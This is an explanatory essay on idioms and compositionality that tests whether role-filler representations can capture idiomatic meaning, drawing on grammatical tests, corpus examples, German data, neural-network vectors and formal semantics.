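# Do idioms show that language needs more than roles and fillers?

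## What idioms are and what a role-filler representation is

In English, "he kicked the bucket" can mean that a man died, but "he kicked the pail" cannot, even though "bucket" and "pail" are near synonyms and the two sentences have the same grammar. "Kick the bucket" is an idiom, a conventional phrase whose meaning a listener cannot predict from the ordinary meanings of its words. In linguistics and philosophy, idioms are a standard difficult case for the view that a sentence gets its meaning from its words and their arrangement.

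Idioms look especially awkward for one account of how a mind or a machine might hold a sentence, as a set of words, each paired with its position. Such a system would store "he kicked the bucket" with "he" as the subject, "kicked" as the verb and "the bucket" as the object. If "pail" replaces "bucket", the system has the same meanings in the same positions, so it ought to treat the two sentences alike, even though only the one with "bucket" normally means that he died.

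Fixed phrases are also common. *Dancing with Deer* (2025), a paper on multiword expressions, cites an estimate that phrases that function as single units of meaning make up 30 to 50 per cent of an English speaker's vocabulary. The estimate depends on how such phrases are defined, and it includes many that are far more regular than "kick the bucket".

### Roles, fillers and compositionality

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) call the elements of a structure its fillers and the positions they occupy its roles. In "cats chase dogs", the filler "cats" has the role of subject, "chase" the role of verb and "dogs" the role of object. "Dogs chase cats" contains the same set of words, {cats, chase, dogs}, so a system that kept only the set could not tell the chaser from the chased. Pairing each word with its role distinguishes the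 two sentences by recording who does what. Roles and fillers also describe structures outside language, such as the fraction 3/7, where the filler 3 has the role of numerator.

A cruder way to get the same effect is to treat "cats-as-subject" and "cats-as-object" as two unrelated symbols. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, object that the number of symbols grows too large. Their test sentences, such as "the actor will see the chef", draw subjects and objects from a list of 77 occupations. Those nouns alone would require 154 unrelated symbols, compared with 77 fillers and 2 roles if the two are kept separate. Worse, a system exposed to "chef" only as an object would have no basis for handling it as a subject.

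Nothing so far requires a filler to be a word. McCoy and colleagues note that their formalism allows fillers with internal structure, though their experiments use simple ones. The trouble with idioms starts with a narrower kind of role-filler representation, called *strict* here, in which every filler is a single word with its ordinary meaning and contributes independently of the others. Independence means that replacing "bucket" with "pail" makes the same difference after "kick" as after "punt". It does not, because the swap removes the reading of "kick the bucket" on which somebody dies, and "punt the bucket" has no such reading.

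Idioms seem to violate both halves of that definition. Socolof, Cheung and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Idioms*, describe them by two properties: the words have unconventional meanings, and they have those meanings only because the other words are present. The first property is a problem for "ordinary meaning", and the second is a problem for "independently".

The older and more general idea behind this is compositionality, the principle that the meanings of an expression's parts, together with the way they combine, determine the meaning of the whole. The main reason for believing it is that people understand sentences they have never encountered. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* gives the example of a sentence about a cauliflower-shaped spacecraft from Saturn appearing on television. Readers understand it without having been taught it, presumably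 by working it out from the words. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) points out, this kind of argument cannot rule out isolated exceptions, so people may work out most new sentences from their parts without working out every phrase that way.

Compositionality is much looser than strict role-filler representation. It requires only that the same part meanings, combined in the same way, always yield the same whole. The parts need not contribute independently, and the principle does not fix what counts as a part. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Compositionality* notes that a frozen expression like "a lot of" can be treated as a single unit. So a phrase can have no strict role-filler representation and still be consistent with compositionality. According to PhilPapers, an index of philosophical work, some philosophers think the principle is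 false because of cases like idioms, while others think it is trivially true.

### Conventional, unpredictable, indivisible

In *Idioms*, Nunberg, Sag and Wasow (1994) complained that generative grammarians, who describe a language as a system of rules for producing its sentences, had widely equated being an idiom with being noncompositional. This treats at least three different properties as one.

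A phrase is conventional if speakers have settled on it. "Brush one's teeth" is conventional because "scrub one's teeth" would describe the act just as well, but people don't say it. In *Idioms*, a handbook chapter on how formal grammars treat such phrases, Sailer (2024) counts "brush one's teeth" as an idiom in the broadest sense. It is not an idiom under the definition used here, because anyone who knows the words will understand it the first time they hear it.

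A phrase is predictable if someone who knows every word in it, but has never met the phrase, could work out what it means. "She let the cat out of the bag" is surely not predictable, since somebody has to explain it. Sailer calls an idiom transparent if speakers can still see a link between its literal and its idiomatic meaning. For some speakers "saw logs", meaning to snore, is transparent because the noises are alike. But hindsight makes predictability easy to misjudge, because seeing the link once somebody has pointed it out is much easier than guessing the meaning without help. A learner who hears that her uncle sawed logs all night may reasonably think he was cutting wood.

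Whether an idiom's meaning can be divided among its words depends on the meaning itself, and the question arises even for someone who has known the phrase all her life. "Pull strings" means to use one's connections. "Pull" can mean exploit, "strings" can mean connections, and ordinary grammar combines the two. Idioms of this sort are *decomposable*. "Kick the bucket" means die, and no part of that meaning seems to correspond to "bucket", so that idiom is *non-decomposable*. Nunberg and colleagues make the same distinction but call the two kinds "idiomatically combining expressions" and "idiomatic phrases".

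An idiom can have some of these properties without the others. "Saw logs" is transparent to some speakers, but nobody can say which part of snoring the logs represent. In "spill the beans", "spill" means reveal and "the beans" means a secret, but knowing what beans are wouldn't help anyone guess that meaning. A decomposable idiom is still an idiom. A learner who knew that "strings" can mean cords or violins would still have to learn that it can mean connections when used with "pull".

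A paraphrase alone cannot show that the parts of an idiom have their own meanings, because an analyst can devise one that divides any idiom. For example, "kick the bucket" could be divided by saying that "kick" means "lose" and "the bucket" means "one's life". Linguists therefore look for independent evidence that a part has its own meaning, such as whether it can be modified, become the subject of a passive sentence, or be referred to by a pronoun.

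### The argument from idioms

With these terms in place, the case against role-filler representation can take the form of numbered steps.

1. In a strict role-filler representation, two sentences have the same meaning whenever their words have the same ordinary meanings and stand in the same positions.
2. "Bucket" and "pail" have the same ordinary meaning, and they stand in the same position in "he kicked the bucket" and "he kicked the pail".
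3. So a strict role-filler representation gives the two sentences the same meaning.
4. "He kicked the bucket" can mean that he died, and "he kicked the pail" cannot.
5. So strict role-filler representations miss part of what English sentences mean.
6. Every role-filler representation is strict, or comes down to a strict one in the end.
7. So some meanings do not fit role-filler form at all.

The objection to step 2 that perfect synonyms are rare, and that "pail" sounds slightly rustic, is weak because any difference in meaning between "pail" and "bucket" has nothing to do with death. The argument can also be made without "pail". "He kicked the bucket" has a literal reading, built from its words, and a figurative reading, which is its conventional meaning. If the words and positions are the same for both, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy assumes in its version of the argument, then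 no function of words and positions can give both meanings, since a function gives one output for each input.

One possible reply is that the two readings belong to different expressions that sound alike. Westerståhl (1999), in *On the Compositionality of Idioms*, defends compositionality this way. He argues that, at the level where meanings are assigned, the idiomatic version must differ from the literal one, if only by carrying an idiomatic marker. Even if he is right, his account is not strict, because the marker is neither an ordinary word meaning nor an ordinary grammatical position, so steps 1 to 5 still hold.

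The argument depends most on step 6, which looks false. A representation could make "he" the filler of the subject role and "kick the bucket" a single filler of the predicate role, with the meaning "die". This would be a role-filler representation, but not a strict one. Getting from step 5 to step 7 requires explaining what is wrong with it. The most promising objection is that treating the phrase as a single filler loses its individual words, and that these words still have some function in the idiom.

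### Three claims of different strength

The argument therefore offers support for at least three claims, and evidence for a weaker one does not carry over to a stronger one.

The *first claim* is that ordinary word meanings plus positions do not suffice. One sound example establishes it, and a decomposable idiom such as "pull strings" works as well as a non-decomposable one, since "connections" is not an ordinary meaning of "strings". An opponent would have to show that listeners work out the idiomatic meaning from the ordinary ones, perhaps by the general reasoning they use to understand a fresh metaphor. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves room for that with stale metaphors such as "she's on the fence", but not with "I think he's pulling your leg". The claim is also modest, because someone who accepts it can keep words and positions for nearly everything and add a list of exceptions.

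The *second claim* is that language users must store such a list as whole phrases whose parts stay active. A stored phrase is a multiword expression with its own entry and meaning in a lexicon or in memory. The claim needs evidence both that users retrieve the phrase's meaning as a unit and that the words inside it still behave as words, for instance by taking part in grammar or calling up their ordinary meanings. It fails if either of these is false. If an idiom is in effect one long word with spaces in it, its parts are inert. If "strings" merely has an extra sense that is available next to "pull", the user needs two odd word entries and no stored phrase. Sailer and Bargmann (2021), in *A phraseo-lexical analysis of idioms*, describe formal work on idioms as moving back and forth between these positions, with some analyses stressing the unit and others the independence of its parts.

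Facts about a language may not settle what its speakers store. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) separates compositionality as a claim about meaning from compositionality as a claim about mental processes, using an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans. A toy language has ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One speaker might know the twenty word meanings and a rule for combining them, while another might have memorised the hundred sentences one by one. They would agree about every sentence. To tell them apart, one would have to look inside their heads, or teach them an eleventh name in one sentence and see whether they understood it with the other predicates. Idioms raise the same problem, because a grammar that lists "kick the bucket" as a phrase does not show that anyone stores it as one.

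The *third claim* is step 7, that some meanings do not fit role-filler form. Supporting it requires showing that there is a meaning that no choice of roles and fillers reproduces. One choice that works is enough to refute it for a particular idiom, and treating "kick the bucket" as a single filler is already a candidate. But if anything may be a filler, even an entire sentence, the claim is trivially false of every language. A version worth testing has to add conditions, such as a finite stock of fillers, or a requirement that the same scheme handle the idiom's literal reading and grammar as well as its meaning. Under such conditions, the harder cases may be patterns that speakers extend, like "cried her eyes out" and "laughed her head off", because no list of finished phrases would be complete.

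### Vectors, tokens and layers

Much of the recent evidence comes from artificial neural networks, which represent everything as vectors. A vector is a list of numbers, and adding two vectors means adding the numbers in matching positions. McCoy and colleagues give a miniature example: if "dogs" is [2.0, -0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], their sum [2.6, 1.5] can stand for "dogs jump". Real networks often use hundreds or thousands of numbers per vector. Simple addition loses word order, as the bare set of words does, because the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" have the same sum in any order. One remedy is the tensor product representation, or TPR, which also gives each role a vector and multiplies each filler vector with its role vector before adding the results.

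A large language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one. Current language models are mostly transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token, based partly on the vectors of other tokens (only earlier ones, in models that generate text), and adds it to the token's vector. This running sum is called the token's residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for each possible next token.

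A transformer has one vector per token per layer. Before the first layer, the vector the model looks up for "bucket" is the same whether "kick" or "punt" came before it. Some layers later, the vector can contain information about the earlier words, which could include the figurative reading. McCoy and colleagues work on the hypothesis that each token's vector encodes the token itself and everything before it. This hypothesis doesn't settle whether the vectors also keep fillers and roles separate. Russin and colleagues stress that standard neural networks have no built-in constituent structure, the grouping of words into phrases that classical theories assume. If a trained model has such structure, it learned it from text, and researchers can find it only by measuring the vectors or by changing them and observing how the model's behavior changes.

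## Evidence from grammar: how idioms take modifiers, passives and pronouns

If a senator "pulled political strings", listeners understand that he used political connections. The adjective narrows down which connections he used, which would be hard to explain if "strings" had no meaning of its own. Since a clever paraphrase can divide up any idiom, Nunberg and colleagues relied on evidence like this, from grammatical operations that single out one part of a phrase and seem to require that part to have a meaning.

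### Six tests

The table applies six of these operations to two decomposable idioms and two non-decomposable ones. The sign # marks a sentence that, on the standard view, has lost its idiomatic reading. Such a sentence can still be grammatical when read literally, as "The bucket was kicked" is when someone has kicked a pail. Several of the sentences come from Sailer and from *Introduction* by Corver, Van Craenenbroeck and colleagues (2019), which opens a journal issue on verbal idioms. The rest follow the same pattern.

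| Operation | "pull strings" | "spill the beans" | "kick the bucket" | "saw logs" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an adjective | He pulled political strings. | Bob spilled the juiciest beans first. | # Alex kicked the cruel bucket. | # Alex sawed heavy logs. |
| Changing the quantity | He pulled a few strings. | Bob spilled some of the beans. | # Alex kicked a bucket. | # Alex sawed several logs. |
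| Passive | Strings were pulled. | The beans were spilled. | # The bucket was kicked. | # Logs were sawed. |
| Topicalisation | Those strings, he would never pull. | The beans, Bob has most certainly spilled. | # The bucket, Alex kicked. | # Logs, Alex sawed. |
| Ellipsis of the noun | He pulled some strings, and I pulled a few too. | Bob spilled some of the beans, and Ann spilled the rest. | # Alex kicked the bucket, and Kim kicked one too. | # Alex sawed logs, and Kim sawed some too. |
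| Pronoun | He pulled strings, and he was proud of pulling them. | Bob wanted to spill the beans, but Ann spilled them first. | # Alex kicked the bucket, and Kim kicked it too. | # Alex sawed logs, and Kim sawed them too. |

"Juiciest" describes the secrets Bob revealed, not his act of revealing them, so "beans" has to stand for the secrets. Quantity works similarly, since "a few strings" means a few connections. The failure of "kicked a bucket" is weak evidence by itself, because a person dies only once. "Saw logs" is a fairer test because people snore every night. Even so, "Alex sawed several logs" does not mean that he snored several times.

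A passive turns the object of the verb into the subject. Topicalisation puts a phrase at the front of the sentence to mark it as the topic. In English, both work best when the phrase refers to something already introduced in the conversation. In "spill the beans", "the beans" can refer to a secret that has already come up, but on the standard view "the bucket" in "kick the bucket" refers to nothing.

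Ellipsis leaves out words that the listener can recover. It is evidence about the parts of an idiom only when it removes some of the idiom and leaves the rest. "Alex kicked the bucket, and Kim did too" is fine with the idiomatic reading, but the second clause omits the whole phrase, so the sentence doesn't show whether "bucket" means anything.

Pronouns look like the most direct test of whether a noun in an idiom has a meaning of its own, because "them" in "Ann spilled them first" needs something to refer back to, but a pronoun that works is not quite proof. In *On pronominalization and ellipsis in clausal idioms*, Huang and Mendes found that when an idiom includes its own subject, replacing that subject with a pronoun seems to preserve the idiom only if the rest of the phrase is left out too. By that pattern, "Ann said the cat was out of the bag, but it wasn't" should keep the idiomatic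 reading, and "but it wasn't out of the bag" should lose it. If "it" simply referred to the secret, both versions should be equally good.

Corver and colleagues note that people say "spill the details" and "spill the gossip" as well as "spill the beans". "Gossip" has its ordinary meaning there, so the meaning "reveal" comes from "spill".

### An explanation, and how far to trust the judgements

Nunberg and colleagues explain the pattern by whether an idiom's parts have their own meanings. In a flexible idiom they do, so an adjective can modify one of them and a passive sentence can be about one of them. They concluded that the lexicon lists a non-decomposable idiom as a single block, with its words in a set order, and that any operation that disturbs the block destroys the idiom.

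If they are right, grammar offers little support for the second claim, which requires the same idiom to have both a stored phrase and active parts. "Pull strings" would have active parts but wouldn't need to be stored as a phrase. "Kick the bucket" would need to be stored, but its parts would be nearly inactive.

The division is less clear than it looks in the table. Most of the judgements supporting it come from individual linguists consulting their intuitions about sentences they made up, which Corver and colleagues count as a weakness. They also mention idioms that pass some tests and fail others. For example, the pattern in "laughed her head off" allows pronouns and ellipsis but not topicalisation or added adjectives. Some linguists therefore prefer a scale of flexibility to two classes, and in 1970 Bruce Fraser proposed six.

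Judgements about idioms follow a pattern. Reagan (1987), in *The syntax of English idioms*, collected judgements on 41 idioms in seven or eight grammatical variations. The variations judged least acceptable were largely the ones Fraser had predicted, with a correlation of 0.897, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Flexible idioms also tended to be more familiar, with a correlation of 0.401. This link with familiarity is a problem for an explanation based on meaning alone, since people may reject some variations partly because they seldom hear the idiom. A later rating study, *Syntactic flexibility of German and English idioms*, found only partial agreement with the orderings earlier linguists had proposed.

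### Kicked buckets on the web

Corpus evidence avoids the problem of invented sentences, and it counts against the idea that "kick the bucket" is frozen. Bargmann (2023), in *Chopping up Idioms*, collected dozens of uses from websites and books that the standard account rules out. They include modified and plural forms: a household's scanner "finally kicked its bucket", and three famous people "kicked their respective buckets" in one summer. The idiom also appears in the progressive ("Google Reader is kicking the bucket soon") and in the passive, where a writer wanted a custom-sized coffin "when my bucket is kicked". However, Bargmann found no variants with another verb in place of "kick".

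In his view, the idiom consists of separate words that combine by the ordinary rules of syntax. He concludes that treating it as a fixed phrase, or as one long word with spaces in it, is highly implausible.

Some of this evidence is poor. Nine of his examples have the form "have been kicking the bucket to", as in a novel that somebody has been "kicking the bucket to peruse". The same sentence recommends a "perfumed air pocket shower", which is surely a scented bubble bath. The sentence was probably produced by software that disguises copied articles by replacing words with synonyms, and the original probably said "dying to read". Such examples are not evidence of how English speakers use the idiom. Another list is of uses in which kicking someone's bucket means killing them, but it includes a writer who says he kicked the bucket literally.

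The passives are better evidence, but they may not all count against Nunberg and colleagues' original theory. Of Bargmann's thirteen main examples, three mention a "bucket list", a list of things to do before dying, so the word "bucket" already has another use in the context. Nine replace "the" with a possessor, as in "my bucket" or "Stein's bucket". Someone who writes "my bucket" may think of the bucket as her life. The idiom would then be decomposable for her, and the original theory would predict the passive. The uses that mean "kill" fit this reading well, since killing someone is ending their life.

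This reply does not cover passives with plain "the bucket", such as one in which a writer reassures readers about death and adds that "the bucket will be kicked". Bargmann and Sailer's chapter also gives examples with other non-decomposable idioms. In one, somebody looks over at a sleeping friend and can "hear logs being sawed". In another, a newspaper columnist writes that the police had no need to have a cow, meaning to get angry, "but a cow was had". It is hard to see what part of getting angry the cow could represent. Corver and colleagues report that the linguist Christiane Fellbaum, working from English and German corpora, found grammatical variation in all kinds of verbal idioms.

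### The same meaning in German

The German idiom "den Löffel abgeben", literally "to pass on the spoon", means to die. Like "kick the bucket", it consists of a verb and its object, and no part of dying corresponds to the spoon. Yet German speakers can put the object at the front of the sentence, as in "Den Löffel hat er abgegeben" ("he died"). They can also use the passive, as in "Hier wurde der Löffel abgegeben" (literally "here the spoon was passed on"), which means that someone died here. According to Sailer, Nunberg and colleagues acknowledged that non-decomposable idioms in German and Dutch are syntactically versatile.

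If idioms were frozen because their parts lack separate meanings, the German idiom should be frozen too. Bargmann and Sailer instead attribute the difference to the grammatical constructions, which are subject to different conditions in the two languages.

The German passive mainly plays down the subject of the active sentence, and it places only weak conditions on the new subject. It does not even need an object, as in "Hier wird getanzt" (literally "here is danced"), which means that people are dancing here. The English passive turns the object into the subject, and this new subject should be something the listener can already connect with the conversation.

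German and English also differ in fronting. In German, the word in first position may be an empty "es", as in "es hat geregnet" ("it rained"). A German speaker may also front only part of what she wants to emphasise. Asked what happened to a book, she can answer with the equivalent of "To my girlfriend, I gave it", which is an odd answer in English. English topicalisation seems to require the fronted phrase to contribute its own meaning. "Herself Alex watched in the mirror, not Chris" is acceptable, but "Herself Alex perjured" is not, because one can perjure only oneself.

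These conditions predict that "the bucket" can never be topicalised in English, because it contributes nothing that "kick" doesn't (the formal analysis gives both words the meaning "die"). They also predict that the passive is possible when death is already under discussion, as it is in the passage where "the bucket will be kicked" appears. The cow example fits too, since the columnist mentions having a cow in one clause and uses the passive in the next.

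An idiom can also be decomposable and still have no passive. One example is "einen Korb bekommen" (literally "to receive a basket"), which means to get the brush-off, with the basket standing for the rejection. The passive seems to be missing because "bekommen" has none in its ordinary use either. Together with "den Löffel abgeben", which is non-decomposable but has a passive, this example shows that decomposability is neither necessary nor sufficient for an idiom to have a passive.

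There is less evidence from other languages, but it supports the same conclusion. In Estonian, all idioms can take an impersonal passive as long as the understood subject is human. French writers can use "porter la culotte" ("wear the pants") in the passive, although its English counterpart, like "kick the bucket", generally doesn't allow it.

This contradicts Nunberg and colleagues' first approximation, which treats a non-decomposable idiom as a fixed block. But as Sailer points out, they also predicted that an idiom's flexibility would eventually come down to how well its meaning fits the meaning and use of each construction. In Sailer's view, an idiom's meaning does affect its grammar, but less directly than linguists had thought.

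Herzig Sheinfux, Arad Greshler and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal multiword expressions*, suggested that transparency and figurativeness, rather than decomposability, predict an idiom's flexibility. They used a large corpus of Modern Hebrew to test whether more transparent and figurative idioms are more flexible. If they are, a clear link between the literal picture and the idiomatic meaning could let a phrase change form even if its meaning does not divide neatly among its words.

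### What an inserted word applies to

Adjectives provided the opening evidence that "strings" has its own meaning, but an adjective inside an idiom doesn't always describe the noun beside it. "Alex kicked the political bucket" can mean that Alex's political career ended. In that reading, "political" doesn't describe a bucket, and "bucket" doesn't need to mean anything.

*Idioms and the syntax/semantics interface of descriptive content vs. reference* (Gehrke and McNally, 2019) uses a classification that Thomas Ernst introduced in 1981. In *external modification*, the adjective modifies the whole phrase. "Don't rock the sociological boat" means roughly "don't, sociologically speaking, cause trouble". In *internal modification*, the adjective modifies the noun's idiomatic meaning. When people jump on "the horse-drawn Reagan bandwagon", the bandwagon is a movement, and "horse-drawn" means that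 the movement is old-fashioned. Only internal modification is evidence that the noun has an idiomatic meaning.

Ernst's example of someone "casting Marxist pearls before capitalist swine" makes it difficult to treat every adjective inside an idiom as a comment on the whole phrase. The ideas were Marxist and the audience was capitalist, and two adverbs on the whole phrase would not show which was which. If every such adjective did apply to the whole phrase, even "pull political strings" would mean "politically, pull strings", and adjectives would no longer be evidence that the parts of an idiom have separate meanings.

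Writers also produce examples like this outside linguistics papers. Bruening (2019), in *Idioms, Collocations, and Structure*, cites the title "The Feminist Cat is out of the Marxist Bag". *The Cat and the Brocaded Bag* takes its title from a sentence about an author who "lets the ideological cat out of the brocaded bag of prose". "Brocaded" literally describes a physical bag, and a reader has to apply it to the prose. An interpreter who had replaced the idiom with "reveal a secret" could not do this, because there would be no bag left to connect "brocaded" to the prose.

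In Ernst's remaining type, *conjunction modification*, the adjective describes the noun's literal meaning while the phrase keeps its idiomatic one. In one of his examples, a refugee "bit his thirst-swollen tongue and kept to himself". He held back from speaking, and his tongue was swollen with thirst. Likewise, pulling someone's tattooed leg means playfully deceiving a person who has a tattoo on his leg. To understand such a sentence, a listener needs both the idiomatic meaning of the phrase and the ordinary meaning of the noun.

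This is the best grammatical evidence for the part of the second claim that says the words inside an idiom stay active. Critics often dismiss such examples as wordplay. Gehrke and McNally answer that the critics would first have to define wordplay, and that even a pun works only if people can access both readings at once. That is right, but it shows only that people can recover the literal meaning, not that they habitually do. Someone who can recover the literal tongue when "thirst-swollen" makes it relevant may ignore it when she hears plain "bit his tongue". Tongues and legs are also easy cases because the people in the story really have them, whereas there is usually no bucket nearby when someone "kicks the bucket".

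### Determiners and the two jobs of a noun phrase

Determiners, words such as "the", "some" and "many", pose a different problem. Dictionaries list "rock the boat" and "cut corners", but Gehrke and McNally cite web examples, collected by Bruening and colleagues, such as "This'll rock some boats" and companies that "Cut Too Many Corners". Grammarians usually assume that a determiner first combines with its noun and that the resulting phrase then combines with the verb. But an idiom's special meaning depends on the verb and the noun together, and if they form a fixed unit, it is unclear how "too many" can come between them.

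Their solution separates two jobs that a noun phrase does. The noun describes a kind of thing, and a determiner such as "some" or "those" connects that description to particular things in the situation. In "pull some strings", the descriptions of "pull" and "strings" combine first to give the description of using connections. The determiner separately introduces some connections into the conversation. The verb and noun can therefore select each other's special meanings regardless of the determiner between them.

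Ordinary language seems to need the same separation. "Extinct" can describe a kind of animal, such as the dodo, but not an individual called Max. German "pflücken" ("pluck") can take a dandelion as its object, but not a book from a shelf. These preferences depend on what the noun describes, and changing "a" to "every" doesn't affect them. Gehrke and McNally cite Sailer's observation that no verb seems to require a determiner like "every" regardless of the noun.

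The proposal explains why some idioms allow variation, but it doesn't imply that all do. "Shoot the breeze", meaning to chat, has practically no variants without "the". The main consequence for role-filler representations is that a filler for "pull strings" cannot be just the finished phrase and its meaning, because it must leave room for a determiner that adds its own meaning.

### Ordinary grammar inside, and phrases without it

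Even idioms that fail every test in the table follow ordinary grammatical rules. People say "kicked the bucket" and "might kick the bucket", but not "kick-the-bucketed". Irregular verbs keep their irregular forms, as in "bit the dust". The first syllable of the German verb "abgeben" splits off in main clauses, and it does so in the idiom too: "Alex gab den Löffel ab" is grammatical and "Alex abgab den Löffel" is not. Corver and colleagues quote the linguist Martin Everaert's view that words in idioms never lose their original properties. The "kick" in "kick the bucket" therefore takes the same endings as any other use of the verb, even if it has no separate meaning.

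Idioms may also inherit aspect, which is whether a verb presents an event as ongoing, repeated or complete. A patient can be dying for weeks, but the standard claim is that "kick the bucket" cannot appear in the progressive, as in "was kicking the bucket". If the idiom simply meant "die", it should allow the progressive too. One explanation is that the idiom still presents the event as momentary, like an actual kick.

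Bargmann disputes the claim with progressives such as the one about Google Reader. Some of his examples were probably produced by synonym software. Many of the others describe either a scheduled future or a series of deaths, as in "pretty much everyone in Hollywood is kicking the bucket right now". Verbs for momentary events allow both readings, as in "the guests are arriving". A few examples do describe a gradual decline, such as one writer's complaint about people who think "photography is kicking the bucket". So the restriction looks like a strong tendency. Merchant (2019), in *Idioms at the Interface(s)*, takes restrictions on aspect and limits on moving an idiom's parts as evidence that the grammar builds a sentence without the sounds of its words. In his model, the grammar works with silent elements that have distinct meanings.

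Some fixed phrases are even less regular. "By and large" joins a preposition to an adjective, which English grammar does not otherwise allow, and neither word inflects or accepts a modifier. "Of course" and "ad hoc" are similarly rigid. Such phrases can reasonably be described as long words with spaces, and a role-filler representation can treat each one as a single filler without losing much.

However, irregular grammar does not always make a phrase rigid. "Trip the light fantastic", meaning to dance, has an object that no ordinary rule produces, but its verb still inflects. "Trice" hardly occurs outside "in a trice", so a strict role-filler representation has almost no ordinary meaning to assign it. "Headway" is nearly as restricted, but it plainly means progress, and "little headway was made" is normal English.

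Fixed wording can also occur without any special meaning. Bruening observes that "blow one's nose" allows hardly any substitutions, although every word in it is literal. In "miss the boat", "miss" has its ordinary meaning and "boat" does not, and people don't say "catch the boat" to mean seizing an opportunity. So fixed wording does not establish that the meaning belongs to the phrase as a whole.

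### From sentences to storage

A writer could produce "the bucket will be kicked" in any of three ways. She may have special entries for "kick" and "bucket" and combine them by ordinary rules, as in Bargmann's analysis. She may store the whole phrase with its grammatical structure and make it passive. Or she may know the idiom only in its usual form and alter it deliberately, trusting readers to recognise the original from the remaining words. The sentence alone doesn't show which way it was produced, whether it comes from a corpus or a neural network.

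Counting natural passives of "kick the bucket" would help only a little. Bargmann and Sailer call them "admittedly few", and Bargmann lists examples without giving the number of ordinary uses to compare them with. Even a reliable rate would reflect other influences as well as grammar, such as how often people have reason to make death the topic of a sentence. Linguists can avoid this problem by inventing sentences and holding the context constant. But when a reader rejects an invented sentence, the rejection alone doesn't show whether the reader found it ungrammatical, unfamiliar or merely pointless.

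The examples in Bargmann's collection also come from many different people. One writer may use "bucket" to mean her life, while for another the word may have no meaning apart from the phrase. Together they could produce every sentence in the collection without either having the flexible idiom that it seems to document. This is Evans's problem of the hundred sentences again, except that here the speakers disagree about some of the sentences.

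## Evidence from formal semantics: whether idioms break compositionality

Collections of real sentences don't show how their writers produced them. Formal semanticists, who study meaning with mathematical tools, instead ask whether rules of a given kind could produce a language's meanings at all, which they can prove or disprove.

### The principle and the substitution condition

Take a grammar with a rule F that joins two expressions, as one rule of English joins a verb to its object, and let m(a) stand for the meaning of an expression a. The meanings are compositional if every such rule has a function r for which

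m(F(a, b)) = r(m(a), m(b))

whenever F(a, b) is meaningful. The parts of a meaningful expression must also be meaningful themselves. Different rules can have different functions, and r need not be simple or natural. It only has to give one output for each pair of meanings.

An equivalent condition, often easier to check, is that replacing a part with a synonym keeps the meaning of the whole. If a and a* are synonyms, then m(a) = m(a*), so r has the same inputs for F(a, b) as for F(a*, b) and must give the same output. For example, "Sally sweats" should mean the same as "Sally perspires".

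Conversely, suppose that swapping synonyms never changes the meaning of the whole. Then r can be a lookup table. To fill in the entry for two meanings x and y, we take any two expressions with those meanings that F can join, and enter the meaning of the result. The choice of expressions doesn't matter, because swapping in synonyms wouldn't change that meaning. This direction also assumes that synonyms fit into the same places in a sentence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "likely" and "probable" don't, since the Spurs can be "likely to win" but not "probable to win". For the equivalence to hold, a semantics would have to give those two words different meanings.

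Suppose a toy language has the verbs "kick" and "lift", the synonymous objects "the bucket" and "the pail", and one rule that combines them into four phrases. The function for that rule needs only two entries, one for kicking a pail and one for lifting a pail. But if "kick the bucket" means "die", the first entry would have to be "die" for that phrase and "kick a pail" for "kick the pail", and a function can't have two outputs for the same input.

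The argument from "pail" is better than the more common one, that combining "kick" and "the bucket" in the usual way does not yield "die". Westerståhl replies to the common argument by saying that compositionality requires only some function from the meanings of the parts to the meaning of the whole, not the usual one. The argument from "pail" rules out every such function, because "bucket" and "pail" mean the same thing, so any function would 
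give "kick the bucket" and "kick the pail" the same meaning.

### Three ways to add an idiom

He avoids the problem by assigning meanings to derivations instead of strings of words. A derivation records which rules produced a phrase, and from which parts. Linguists already need derivations to explain ordinary ambiguity, such as whether "old men and women" includes young women. If "kick the bucket" has two derivations, one can mean "kick a pail" and the other "die".

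Westerståhl therefore starts with a language whose meanings are compositional, gives one of its phrases an idiomatic meaning, and works out how to extend the grammar so that the language stays compositional. He finds three ways to do this: adding a new atom, a second rule, or extra senses for the words. The table lists what the first two add to the toy language.

| Phrase | Literal reading | Reading added by a new atom | Reading added by a second rule |
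|---|---|---|---|
| kick the bucket | kick a pail | die | die |
| kick the pail | kick a pail | none | die |
| lift the bucket | lift a pail | none | lift a pail (again) |
| lift the pail | lift a pail | none | lift a pail (again) |

An atom is an expression without parts, though this one looks like a phrase. Adding it removes the problem with "pail", because the atom doesn't contain the word "bucket", so there is nothing to swap. The atom can still inflect, since the rule that produces the literal "kicked the bucket" also produces the idiomatic one. Whether it has a passive depends on what the passive rule applies to. If the rule applies to the verb, the idiom has no passive, because the atom contains no separate verb. If the rule applies to whole verb phrases, the grammar will generate an idiomatic "the bucket was kicked", and something else has to make it meaningless, such as the fact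 that "die" has no passive.

An idiom treated as an atom has no internal parts. This analysis therefore cannot produce "kicked their respective buckets", one of the forms Bargmann found, or explain how an adjective can modify one word of an idiom, as when a refugee bites his thirst-swollen tongue.

The second rule keeps the parts. It is a copy of the rule that joins verb and object, with a new name and its own semantic function. That function returns "die" for the meanings of "kick" and "the bucket", and otherwise gives the same result as the ordinary function. Since its inputs are meanings, and "bucket" and "pail" mean the same thing, "kick the pail" also gets the reading "die". Westerståhl considers this relatively harmless. A semanticist can also avoid it by declaring the unwanted derivation meaningless, because the formal principle applies only to expressions that have a meaning. The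 grammar then has to refer to the word "bucket" as well as to its meaning, because it must rule out the synonym "pail".

In *Compositionality II*, Pagin and Westerståhl defend copying a rule for one idiom, which may look like cheating. They argue that if both readings had the same rule and parts, the phrase would be ambiguous, and the principle applies only after someone has separated the readings. This protects the principle but gives no independent reason to believe in the copied rule, which is introduced only to produce one reading. The copied rule comes closer than the atom to the second claim, because the words keep their ordinary meanings and the idiomatic meaning belongs to their combination, but those ordinary meanings do not appear in the idiom's meaning, which is just "die".

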